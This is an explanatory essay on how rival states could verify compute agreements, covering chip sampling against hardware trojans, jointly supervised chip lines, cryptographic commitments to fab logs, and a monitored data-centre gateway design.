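The IAEA uses the same reasoning to decide how many containers of nuclear material to check. Inspectors first decide what chance, b, they will accept of missing every altered item. With N items in the batch, they can rearrange the first formula to find the sample they need:

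sample size = N × (1 − b^(1/n))

This approximation took its current form in the early 1990s and lets inspectors work out the sample size on a pocket calculator, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*. It errs on the side of checking too many items, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller in every case relevant to safeguards.

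For a batch of 10,000 chips and a 5 per cent chance of missing every altered one, the formula gives these results, assuming that imaging always reveals the change:

| Altered chips in the batch | Chips to destroy | Chips left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 10 | 2,589 | 7,411 |
| 100 | 296 | 9,704 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 9,970 |

If a batch of 10,000 chips contained one altered chip, inspectors would have to destroy 9,500 chips to be 95 per cent sure of finding it. If they missed it, it would be among the 500 left.

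Imaging so many chips would also take impractically long. At 28 nanometres, Puschner's team took about 16 days per chip to image the bottom layer alone. At that speed, a sample of 9,500 would keep more than 400 microscopes busy for a year. A one-in-a-thousand sample from a million chips would need about 44 microscopes for a year, which is expensive but conceivable for two governments.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a host stealing material has to take at least a certain amount. One example in the IAEA's 1982 safeguards manual is a store of 360 containers, each holding 375 grams of plutonium. A host that wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty at least 22 of them, so inspectors who check 48 have a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty one. Most of their checks leave the container usable.

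A host could instead take a little from each of many containers, too little for a quick check to detect. The IAEA responds by checking many containers roughly and a few very precisely. A few precise checks can be enough because a host that steals less from each container has to steal from more of them. A saboteur in a fab doesn't face this trade-off and could alter a single chip, adding a trojan as small as the one Yang and colleagues built. Quick tests would miss the trojan, and a small sample chosen for careful imaging would probably not include that chip.

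### Altered masks and swapped chips

These odds depend heavily on how many chips the saboteur's method alters. If a mask holds only one copy of the design and someone alters it, every chip printed from that mask has the change. Inspectors then need to examine only one chip, provided they can recognise the change. In practice they would want a few, in case dirt or a slip during delayering spoiled the first.

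Smaller changes are harder to catch. The next table assumes a production run of a million chips, with 10-square-millimetre dies on 200-millimetre wafers. It also assumes that inspectors take one chip in a thousand at random and always recognise a change.

| What the saboteur alters | Altered chips | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, swapped after production | 1 | 0.1% |
| One exposure on one wafer | About 80 | 8% |
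| One whole wafer | About 2,800 | 94% |
| One lot of 25 wafers | About 70,000 | Almost 100% |
| Every chip, through a mask | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Inspectors can improve on these odds by taking one die from every wafer. They would then be certain to catch a wafer on which every chip had been altered. A million chips would come from about 360 wafers, so this method would destroy fewer than 400 chips, compared with 1,000 for the random sample.

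A mask for such a small chip would usually carry many copies of the design, perhaps 80. If a saboteur altered just one copy, only one chip in 80 would have the trojan. Inspectors would need to examine about 240 random chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. They could instead examine one chip from each of the 80 positions, or compare the copies on the mask with each other. Checking the mask would be quicker and would not destroy any chips.

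The sample would probably still miss a single bad exposure, so inspectors need the scanner's record of which mask it used each time. The sample is practically useless against someone who swaps one finished chip for an altered copy. To guard against such a swap, the two states would have to rely on custody and on identifiers that are hard to copy.

### Drawing the sample and guarding the rest

The fab could pick only clean chips if it chose the sample, and the inspecting party could pick chips in a pattern that let it learn something about the process, or the host could suspect it of doing so. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a way to draw a sample that neither side chooses. They designed it for private collections of data, such as secret test questions for AI models, but it would also work for a list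 of chips.

The fab would first list every chip in the batch and register a hash of each entry with several independent servers, so that it could not change the list later. A fixed rule would then use a random number, generated after registration, to choose which chips to destroy, and anyone could check the result. The number would come from a public network that produces one every three seconds. No single party controls the network, and nobody can predict the number.

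A dishonest host might register several versions of the list and reveal only one whose draw misses the altered chips. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items, of which ten are bad and 100 are sampled. One draw misses all ten bad items about 35 per cent of the time. If the host can secretly make five draws and keep the best, it escapes detection 88 per cent of the time. The two states would therefore have to accept only one list per batch. They should also treat any selected chip that the fab could not produce as a failure, because otherwise the host could lose the altered ones on purpose.

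Randomly selecting chips from the fab's list does not reveal chips that the fab left off it. To rule out omissions, inspectors would have to confirm that the listed chips and the rejects add up to the number of dies on the wafers. Certification by sampling therefore depends on an accurate count.

Once the draw is public, the host knows which chips the inspectors will destroy. It could replace an altered chip in the sample with a clean one, or a clean chip outside the sample with an altered one. Both sides should therefore seal the whole batch before the draw. The surviving chips would have to stay under seal or in view until they are installed in a data centre, and Aarne and Petrie recommend shipping them in packaging that reveals tampering.

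A label would not show whether someone had swapped a chip on the way to the data centre. If each chip had generated its own secret key, inspectors there could send it a random number to sign and check the signature against the public key on the list. A replacement could not produce a valid signature unless someone had copied the key. The chip could also contain a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on tiny accidental differences between chips, so even an exact copy of the design would respond differently. But these checks only confirm that the chip is the one on the list, so an altered chip would pass if the fab had listed it.

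A destroyed chip can't sign anything. To tie the microscope images to a chip on the list, the two sides could watch the chip sign a fresh number, then open it together and keep it in view until the imaging is finished.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, suggests secretly adding altered chips to the sample to see whether the examiners notice. Both states could then estimate q, the chance of recognising an alteration, instead of guessing it. The workshop did not settle what should happen if an examiner missed a planted chip or reported a trojan in one that nobody had planted. The planted chips would also be dangerous, because someone would have to make working trojans and keep them all out of the supply.

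### Violations that need one chip and violations that need thousands

Sampling chips works much better against cheating on a training run than against spying. To hide a large training run, a host would need altered chips throughout a data centre. Aarne and Petrie think a few compromised devices might be enough to break rules on fine-tuning a model or making it available to users, though doing so on a large scale would take more. A single compromised device might be enough to get a powerful model out of a protected data centre.

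Shavit's figures for inspecting AI chips in use show that larger training runs can be caught with far fewer checks. Shavit assumes the world has 10 million chips, each of which occasionally saves a record of the model it is training, and that inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would need only ten of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year, so inspectors would have to check about 2.4 million chips a year. A projected run for a model with 10 trillion parameters would occupy about 412,000 chips, and inspectors could catch it by checking 58.

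*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a device with both kinds of risk. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits that stop it from working unless it regularly receives a valid licence. The main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Petrie would image a sample of chips to look for changes made in the factory. If a saboteur had altered 10,000 chips, a one-in-a-thousand sample would miss them all only about once in 22,000 attempts. But Petrie also wants to stop anyone using the circuits to leak data. A spy might need only one altered chip for that, and the same sample would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

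The design of a monitoring system also affects how many altered chips a cheat needs. If each of the 10,000 AI chips in a data centre had its own logging device, the host would have to corrupt thousands of loggers to hide a training run that used all the chips. If 50 devices monitored the wires leaving the data centre instead, the host would need to alter at most 50, and a one-in-a-thousand sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching any. However, inspectors could reasonably destroy a larger share of a smaller production run. If the plant made only 10,000 of these devices, destroying about 580 would raise the chance to 95 per cent.

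A saboteur also has to get the altered chip to the right place. Aarne and Petrie recommend giving each customer a random assortment of devices, so that a saboteur cannot send a bad batch to a chosen buyer. Suppose the target is a data centre that receives 1 per cent of the plant's output. For a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one altered chip there, the saboteur would have to alter about 300. A one-in-a-thousand sample would then have a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, compared with 0.1 per cent if the saboteur could send a single altered chip directly to the target.

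Random allocation helps much less if the spy would accept any data centre in the rival state. If two states split the output equally, a single altered chip has a 50% chance of going to the rival, and inspectors would almost certainly not have sampled it.

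## How a jointly supervised chip line could be run

Sampling would almost never catch a single altered chip, so two rival states would also have to supervise the line that made their verification chips. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for AI verification from 2023, treated attacks on the chip supply chain as a major global issue beyond its scope. It suggested only that designers publish the security circuits that a chip's other protections depend on. Other researchers have since begun to work out what supervision would involve.

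### Three proposals for overseeing production

Aarne and Petrie give the longest list of measures. An international body would oversee production, or each major state would do so independently, or both. Every plant would have cameras, strict access controls and someone from each major bloc on site at all times. The overseers would check the plant's staff for links to intelligence agencies. (Each state would probably assume that the other's representatives had such links anyway.)

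Where feasible, the fab's machines would be locked to the approved design, and a representative of the international body would have to authorise any other design. A lock would matter most on the scanners, which use the masks that carry the design. There is little to lock on an etching machine, because it treats the whole wafer alike and holds no copy of the design.

Test houses independent of the manufacturer would test every chip, and a random draw would decide which chips each house received. A saboteur who had corrupted one test house could not be sure the altered chips would go there.

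Aarne and Petrie also want to pay people to try to defeat the oversight. Researchers could receive randomly chosen chips to attack. Selected teams, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to compromise production and earn a reward if they succeeded. This should expose careless mistakes. But an agency that found a very good method might keep it secret for later use, so a reported failure would be only weak evidence that production is secure.

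They conclude that sabotaging even a small number of chips would be extremely difficult. The saboteur would have to alter several machines unnoticed, steer the bad batch to a corrupt test house and avoid detection in the final sample. This is persuasive for a bribed employee, who has to defeat each safeguard separately. But a host government might control both the fab and a test house, and a final sample of one chip in a thousand is very unlikely to include a single altered chip.

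Baker and colleagues offer two ways to confirm that chips match a disclosed design, both of which they mark as technically ambitious. Inspectors could take apart and image a random sample of chips, oversee manufacture, or do both. Imaging doesn't require anyone in the fab, but it misses rare alterations. Oversight can cover every chip, but it depends on the host's machines and cooperation. The case for doing both is therefore strong.

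Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security-critical part of a chip to speed up imaging. They warn that securing hardware in these ways may be slow and expensive and may require companies to disclose a lot of intellectual property. They add that the disclosures may matter less than they first appear to, partly because large parts of the leading AI chip designs have reportedly been stolen already.

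The two groups differ on how much of the oversight to keep secret. Aarne and Petrie would publish all of it, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway. Baker and colleagues lean towards keeping some details confidential, so that a cheater has to worry about checks it does not know about. On a joint line, the two states could publish the procedures but choose dies and inspection times at random, so that the host would know the rules but could not predict which dies would be checked or when.

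Ilhan and colleagues found no single technique sufficient and propose tiers of assurance, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. A verification chip would presumably belong in the top tier, while ordinary AI chips might need only counting and good records. The neutral authorities that Ilhan and colleagues envision would need ways to check data without seeing companies' secrets. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes one such method, which lets a customer check the properties of a block of circuitry before buying it, without relying on a trusted third party.

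Ilhan and colleagues want to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", whereas the Pentagon's expert panel thought nobody could measure assurance. Inspectors could measure some aspects of assurance, such as how often a laboratory spots a planted alteration, but not the chance that a saboteur has thought of a method they haven't.

Neutral authorities may also be hard to find. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to inspect AI development. This is partly why they want a device to do the inspecting, although the device's supply chain would also need monitoring to everyone's satisfaction. Baker and colleagues note that a neutral inspectorate is less likely to steal secrets but may take longer to set up and would lack a major state's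 intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries.

### A worked illustration

The following arrangement is an illustration, not a published plan. Suppose the United States and China want a million simple verification chips of 10 square millimetres each, made on a 130-nanometre process. An American fab sets aside an area with its own scanners, testers and packaging machines. The fab does no military work there, following advice from Harack and colleagues to keep sensitive assets away from AI hardware that inspectors visit.

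Chinese resident inspectors would live near the plant. The American government would have its own supervisors on the line, because the United States would also use the chips and would have to guard against tampering by the Chinese inspectors. Inspectors and supervisors would work in pairs, one from each state, at four posts: the mask store, the scanners, the packaging area and a joint laboratory. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position around the clock takes four or five people. Each state would need about 20 people for the four posts, fewer than the 30 inspectors allowed at each missile plant.

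**Design.** Engineers from both states write the design together, starting from public circuits such as those of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, and explain every choice to each other in writing. Aarne and Petrie recommend this because a weakness can be hard to spot in a finished design. They cite speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. An engineer who has to justify an odd choice over the alternatives will find it harder to slip in a weakness. When both teams are satisfied, each computes a hash of the layout file and signs it.

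**Masks.** A pair of inspectors goes to the mask shop and images all 30 or so masks. Each mask carries about 80 copies of the chip, and the inspectors also compare these copies with one another. The masks then go into a cabinet with two locks, one for each state.

**Printing.** Each lot of 25 wafers goes to the scanners about 30 times over six weeks. Each time, the pair unlocks one mask, watches the host's staff load it and checks that the wafers are the same ones as before. Each exposure covers 80 chips and a wafer holds about 2,800, so a layer takes about 35 exposures per wafer, or 875 for the lot. A sensor on the scanner's laser counts the exposures without measuring how much light each one uses. If the count reaches 910, the host has to explain the extra 35. It may have had good reasons to strip and reprint one wafer, and the pair can check this. The laser also fires during calibration,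 so the two sides would have to agree in advance how to recognise calibration.

**Other processing.** Between the wafers' passes through the scanners, the host's staff etch, dope and polish them with no inspectors present. Every day the staff give the inspectors a hash of the machines' logs. Inspectors can ask for readings from the test transistors and for pictures of dies they choose, taken before the next layer covers them.

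**Testing and packaging.** After the last exposure, a pair stays with the wafers or seals them. The pair also accounts for every die, good or bad, which reveals the yield. The host has to accept this, though the yield of such an old process should be worth little to a competitor.

**Keys and shipment.** Each packaged chip generates its own secret key, and the pair records the matching public key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors, suggests putting the public keys of verified chips on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly edit. With only two states involved, a list signed by both would probably work as well. The pair then seals the whole batch and draws the sample. A second random draw divides the remaining chips between the two countries, and the chips ship in boxes with both states' seals.

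| Step | Who is present | What both sides record | What the host may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers from both states | Reasons for each choice; hash of the layout | Nothing in the design |
| Masks | A pair, with the mask shop's staff | Images of every mask; seal numbers | How it calculates optical corrections |
| Printing | A pair, with the host's staff | Mask, wafers and number of exposures | Focus and dose |
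| Other processing | The host's staff | Daily hash of machine logs; chosen pictures and readings | Recipes, gases and materials |
| Testing and packaging | A pair, with the host's staff | Every die; fuse settings | Settings of the packaging machines |
| Keys and shipment | A pair, with the host's staff | Public keys; sample draw; seal numbers | Nothing |

### The joint laboratory

The laboratory would work somewhat like the one at Rokkasho, where two inspectorates share the rooms but judge the results separately. For each lot, it would take apart 25 chips, one from each wafer. If it chose chips from mask positions it had not yet examined, it would cover all 80 positions by the fourth lot.

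Both sides would receive the same images and use their own software to compare them with the approved layout. Each would register a hash of its verdict before seeing the other's, so that neither could change its answer to match. The images would stay in the laboratory behind two locks.

The laboratory could issue a short report giving one of three results for each chip: match, mismatch or, for spoiled samples, inconclusive. The report would also state whether the test transistors and layer thicknesses were within agreed limits, without giving the readings. The host would learn nothing new from the report, and the inspecting party's government would get an answer without a file of process data.

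Neither side should trust a microscope that only the other controls. Each side could supply one from a different manufacturer, and they could image the same areas with both. They could also test the microscopes on a piece of silicon with a known pattern. A microscope altered to hide a particular trojan might pass that test, but its images of a chip containing the trojan would differ from the other microscope's.

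The laboratory would need to know how often it missed a real change. Planting working trojans in the sample would be dangerous, so the fab could instead print a trial lot with harmless alterations, such as a missing piece of unconnected filler metal. Staff could slip some of these chips in among the samples and destroy the rest. The detection rate would only be a guide, because a clever trojan may be harder to see than a missing piece of metal. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the first batch through the full oversight process, which would be a good time to run this test.

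Each state could also take a few randomly chosen chips home to examine using methods it did not want to reveal. These chips would never go back into the supply. A state could easily fake a discovery in its own laboratory, so a finding there would not count as proof, but it would entitle the state to a joint examination of more chips from the same wafer.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's report, goes further and suggests publishing the chip's design so that outsiders can analyse it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. States that took no part in the supervision could then check the chips for themselves.

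### Committing to machine logs without showing them

The machines' logs contain the fab's recipes, so the host will not want to show them. But if inspectors wait until something looks suspicious before asking for the logs, the host may have already altered them. A cryptographic commitment solves this. The host hands over a hash of the logs now and can reveal the logs later, when inspectors can check them against the hash. Harack and colleagues point out that the owner of a large collection of data can commit to all of it and later reveal only the small part that an inspector picks.

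In the illustration, 25 wafers each go through about 450 steps, producing about 11,250 log entries. An entry might record which machine processed which wafer, when, and at what temperature and pressure. The host attaches a secret random number to each entry and computes a hash of the two together. It then pairs up the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which takes 14 rounds. The inspectors receive only the final hash, which is short enough to write on a sheet of paper.

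Months later, the inspectors might ask to see the entry for wafer 12 at step 200. The host shows them that entry, its random number and the 14 other hashes needed to recompute the final hash. If the result matches the hash on the sheet, the host has not changed the entry. The other 11,249 entries remain secret.

Without the random numbers, an inspector could work out a log entry's contents by guessing. If the entry had only a million plausible combinations of temperature and pressure, a laptop could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matched. Harack and colleagues warn that some older hash functions might let an inspector learn something from the commitment itself. For extra safety, they suggest committing with several functions at once.

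Opening an entry still reveals a setting, so the two states could agree to open entries only during a dispute, or only after several years, when the recipes would be worth less. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a hidden number lies within a certain range, so the host could show that an oven had stayed within agreed limits without revealing its temperature.

A host could also claim to have lost the log. Harack and colleagues describe encrypting AI data with keys from both states so that neither can read it alone. The same method would work for a copy of the log kept at the plant. The host could still refuse to provide its key, but the refusal would be obvious.

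None of this shows that the log was accurate in the first place. If someone has altered an etching machine so that it runs one recipe and records another, the commitment preserves a false record. An extra exposure that the scanner didn't log will also be missing from the commitment. The claim reported by SEMI that signatures and hashes can prevent trojan insertion is therefore too strong.

Inspectors can narrow the gap by computing some of the hashes themselves. A device like those that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centres could sit on the cable between the production-control software and a machine, recording a hash of every instruction sent. It would detect a host that sent one recipe and logged another, but not a machine that did not follow its instructions.

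Inspectors need evidence from the wafer to check the logs. If the log says that a layer is 400 nanometres thick and the laboratory measures 300, something is wrong with the machine or the record. In the illustration, inspectors therefore rely on masks, exposure counts and pictures, and use the logs mainly to investigate problems that those reveal.

### Inspectors who learn the process

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about letting inspectors into data centres, because an inspector walking around one sees little beyond the layout and hardware they came to check. A visit to a fab reveals more, since an experienced chip engineer can learn from the choice and arrangement of the machines. An inspector who lacks the expertise to do this may also miss an odd detour in the production line.

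The best protection against theft is to use a process that is already widely known. The industry introduced 130-nanometre chips around 2001, and many companies know how to make them. In the illustration, the Chinese inspectors would spend most of their time with masks, scanners and finished wafers, and would not see the recipes. The host could also keep newer processes in another building. Inspectors would still learn some things, such as how the company organises maintenance or tracks down faults. The United States would have to accept that loss, as would China if it hosted a similar line.

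With a leading-edge fab, I would not expect these precautions to be enough.

A small lead in yield or speed is worth a great deal in chipmaking, and the host's competitors include companies from the inspecting party's country.

### A host that corrupts its machines

The host maintains the machines and installs their software, so it has many chances to alter them. A 130-nanometre line would also use much of the older equipment that Lapedus reported was vulnerable. Locking a machine to one design, as Aarne and Petrie propose, does not help if the host can rewrite the software that enforces the lock.

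The two states could reduce their dependence on that software. Before production starts, a pair could watch the host reinstall it from a copy whose hash both sides have recorded. The exposure counter and the locks on the mask cabinet would not rely on the host's computers. To print a hidden change on selected transistors, the host would have to smuggle in another mask and falsify the exposure count while a foreign inspector stood next to the scanner.

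Hiding a violation would also take skilled people who could keep a secret. Baker and colleagues interviewed one academic who estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another who estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. They suggest that inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report a violation. More generally, they recommend that a host regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the inspecting party, so that nobody can tell who is there to report something. A loyal team working in a secret government laboratory could still escape notice.

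The host would be most likely to succeed with sabotage that affects whole wafers, but chips that failed early would be more of a nuisance than a means of spying.

### A disputed result that stops shipments

In 1990 a disagreement about an X-ray machine kept a Soviet missile parked at Votkinsk for eight days. Disputes would probably be more frequent at a chip laboratory. If the laboratory wrongly reported a mismatch in 1 per cent of clean chips and examined 25 chips per lot, about 22 per cent of clean lots would have at least one false alarm. A million chips take about 15 lots, so the two sides could expect about three disputes from false alarms.

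A second examination would remove most false alarms. If it had the same error rate as the first and its errors were independent, about one clean lot in 400 would fail both. The laboratory destroys each layer to reach the next, so technicians should keep each layer intact until both sides have accepted the pictures of it, in case they disagree and need the layer as evidence.

If the mismatch persisted, inspectors could go back to the mask, which they can check without destroying anything. If the mask had been altered, they would have to stop every lot printed with it. If it was clean, they could hold back one lot and examine more chips from the same wafer. Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for ambiguous findings in general, which starts with requests for clarification, moves to a focused investigation and then more intrusive checks, and ends with a pause in the suspect activity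 or partial penalties.

The two states would have to decide in advance what happens to a lot if they never agree on it. At Votkinsk, a railcar could usually leave if the scanner stayed broken for four hours. For verification chips, the safer rule is to destroy the disputed lot, because a single bad chip could do lasting damage. But a state could then deliberately slow the agreement down by disputing one lot after another. The agreement could make the challenger pay for any lot that a laboratory in a third country later found clean. It could also forbid either state to switch on new AI chips without verification chips attached, so that stalling would hold up both sides. A few months' stock of finished chips would keep existing data centres supplied in the meantime.

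### When one side's fabs are more advanced

An exchange of inspectors is fairly equal as long as both states can make the chip. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory*, China trails in chips below 16 nanometres but dominates the market at 28 nanometres and above. The two countries could therefore run matching 130-nanometre lines, each with the other's inspectors at its plant. Neither would learn much new, and a host that obstructed inspectors could expect its own to be obstructed in return.

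This balance depends on the chip staying simple. Baker and colleagues estimate that data flows between AI servers at around 100 gigabytes a second per connection, and between individual AI chips at around a terabyte a second. A 130-nanometre chip would struggle to keep up with even the lower rate. It might process a small random sample of the traffic, or check the work of faster chips that nobody fully trusts. To handle all the traffic itself, the verification chip would need a much newer manufacturing process.

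China would then gain more from seeing an advanced foreign fab than the United States would from seeing a Chinese one. The two states could compensate for this by limiting Chinese inspectors to the masks and finished wafers while letting American inspectors see more of the Chinese plant. China might reasonably object that this gave it weaker assurance about chips meant for its own data centres. Another form of compensation, such as a guaranteed share of the output, might be easier to negotiate.

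A very advanced chip would also probably come from a third party. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons, so neither country would regard a plant there as neutral.

An older plant in a third country looks more promising. Singapore, for example, has fabs and packaging plants that already handle secure chips, although the American company GlobalFoundries owns some of the fabs. Both rivals would inspect the plant, and neither would expose its own industry. But they would lose the mutual restraint that comes from hosting each other's inspectors, and either could put pressure on the host. The host would also want something in return, such as payment or access to the chips.

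Any location for the plant would give someone the power to cut off the supply of chips. The Federation of American Scientists warns that China could use its position in older chips to threaten an embargo during a crisis over Taiwan. Two lines in different countries would guard against this better than one, but supervising them would cost roughly twice as much.

### Government interest and export controls in late 2026

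Researchers have produced the detailed plans for joint supervision, but governments have shown some interest in related ideas. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that a trusted verification system could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Letting a rival's inspectors into a fab would be a much bigger step than funding research or endorsing verification in general.

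Research budgets have been small. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no work. They counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for the kind of device Aarne and Petrie propose. Funding announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly was expected to total $2–10 million.

American export controls work against joint supervision. The United States restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China to preserve its lead, and a supervised line would bring Chinese engineers into an American plant. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it. The inspectors might therefore need licences, or the agreement might need to exempt them. Either would be easier to arrange if the line used an old process, because the strictest controls target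 advanced chips.

The controls could also give both governments a reason to want verification chips. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, explained that the United States applied its AI chip controls to whole countries because officials could not reliably tell who held the chips after export. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might achieve its security aims without such broad bans, and American companies could sell more. China would get chips it currently cannot buy, but it would have to let a device report on how the chips were used. It would probably agree only if its own inspectors had watched that device being made.

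## Ways to avoid needing a jointly trusted chip plant

Two states would not need to watch each other make verification chips if each could do its checking with domestically made chips. Cankaya thinks this is the right goal and recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust.

Cankaya bases this partly on the record of nuclear arms control. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a warhead inspection would accept, and he judges that they have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed the main information barriers and found none that satisfied both host and inspectors. Logging AI traffic is a much harder task for a chip than what those devices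 had to do.

However, every device in that review ran on a commercial processor. The review is therefore stronger evidence against trusting commercial chips than against trusting chips made under both sides' supervision, an approach nobody has tried.

### The Glass Perimeter, step by step

Cankaya's alternative is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because glass fibre separates the two sides' computers. The host's AI servers sit in a guarded area, and all their data connections to the outside pass through a monitored gateway. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. The most important is the splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. It has no electronics, and inspectors can check it under a microscope.

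If the United States monitored a Chinese data centre, the host could smuggle out the results of forbidden work in the packets that carry an AI model's answers to customers. Each packet has a header with several numbers that the sender can choose fairly freely, and the host could hide the results there. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the gateway overwrites these numbers with random ones and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message. Whoever chose the random numbers could also hide a message in them, so each side's computer commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

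An American device in the gateway reads the answer and computes a hash of it. Only the hash may go to the United States. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything the device sends, and the host computes the same hash to check that the device has added nothing.

The American device might still hide a signal in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light before it leaves. The host could change the hash during this step, so another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing light back to the American device.

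The host stores the full data on site. Later, the Americans pick some hashes at random and ask the host to account for them. The data behind those hashes go into a sealed audit room in the data centre, which contains at least three separate computers, including one the host trusts, one the Americans trust and one supplied by a third party. Each computer confirms that the data match the hash, reruns the AI model to see whether it gives the same answer, and checks whether the agreement allowed that use.

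The computers compare results before anything leaves the room. If both find no problem, they might release only the hashes they have checked. If the results differ, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate. A host that cannot produce the data fails the check.

Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips that neither side may fully trust. Cankaya proposes that each side's small trusted computer send the question to a fast chip but withhold the recorded answer, so that a corrupted chip cannot simply repeat the answer it is supposed to confirm. The chip might still falsely confirm the answer if the host had hidden a hint in the question, which is one reason to have several parties' machines do the work.

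Random checks work well here because the cheating would be large-scale. If the host misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of the misreported records, however many records there are in total.

### Can the computation be repeated exactly?

An AI model run twice on the same question can give slightly different results, because computers round each sum and may add the same numbers in a different order. A calculator that keeps three significant figures turns 100 + 0.4 into 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. The order in which AI chips add depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling together.

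If the auditors tolerate small differences, the host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits for each token, or word fragment, that a model produces. A data centre with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second. At that rate, a secretly trained one-terabyte model could be leaked in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which the host controls every answer at full capacity, but the leak is far larger than the others they expect to remain, such as faked hardware breakdowns, which would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

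In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether auditors could exactly reproduce the numbers from a host's AI inference. They usually could if they knew the type of AI chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the host had divided the work among chips and how many requests it had processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

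He also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so auditors would not need the same AI chips as the host. In one test on part of a small model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values. He estimates that 3,200 checks a day would need about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many when imitating the rounding is included.

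Some software for compressed models adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which made the results of one tested model unrepeatable. The host would have to avoid such software. A bigger limitation is that the tests covered only models answering questions. Training also often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can avoid this, but doing so makes training slower or less convenient. An agreement that limits training would need evidence that auditors can repeat training runs.

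If the technology improves, the audit room could be replaced by zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. With current methods, one AI chip takes about 13 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that if 100 such chips checked a data centre of 200,000 chips for a day and no proof failed, this could rule out violations in more than 0.028 per cent of requests. But these proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding.

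### Guards, walls and radio signals

The gateway is useless if the host has another way to get data out. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the cables, the outer perimeter, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. This moves much of the inspectors' work from the chip plant to the data centre, and there may be many data centres.

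Cankaya would use jammers, shielding and power-line filters to keep leakage through hidden signals below about 1,000 bits a second, though he does not expect to block every signal. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. A password or the answer to a military question could still leak almost at once, so the inspecting party would also need evidence that the host's chips had no spare computing time for undeclared work.

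The audit room needs much stricter protection because the inspecting party's programmable computers handle the host's secrets there. Even a few leaked bits might matter. An American computer could leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but how to power it securely is still an open question.

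Cankaya and colleagues had not built the gateway when they described it in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at the higher speed, but that equipment relied on one trusted owner. A demonstration should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

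### Paired chips from rival makers

Aarne and Petrie suggest another way to avoid trusting a rival's chip. Each bloc makes a security chip to the same specification, and all the data pass through both. If the two chips' outputs differ, the device locks. A trojan that made the American chip produce a false report would cause a mismatch with the Chinese chip, so each state has to trust only its own. Other countries could also trust the device, provided the two blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the extra chip might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the AI chip's cost to 10 per cent.

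Both sides still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, because a corrupt one could report a match every time. But this part can be simple. Comparing two 64-bit numbers takes 64 logic gates to check the pairs of bits and 63 more to combine the results. A manufacturer could make these gates large enough for both sides to inspect.

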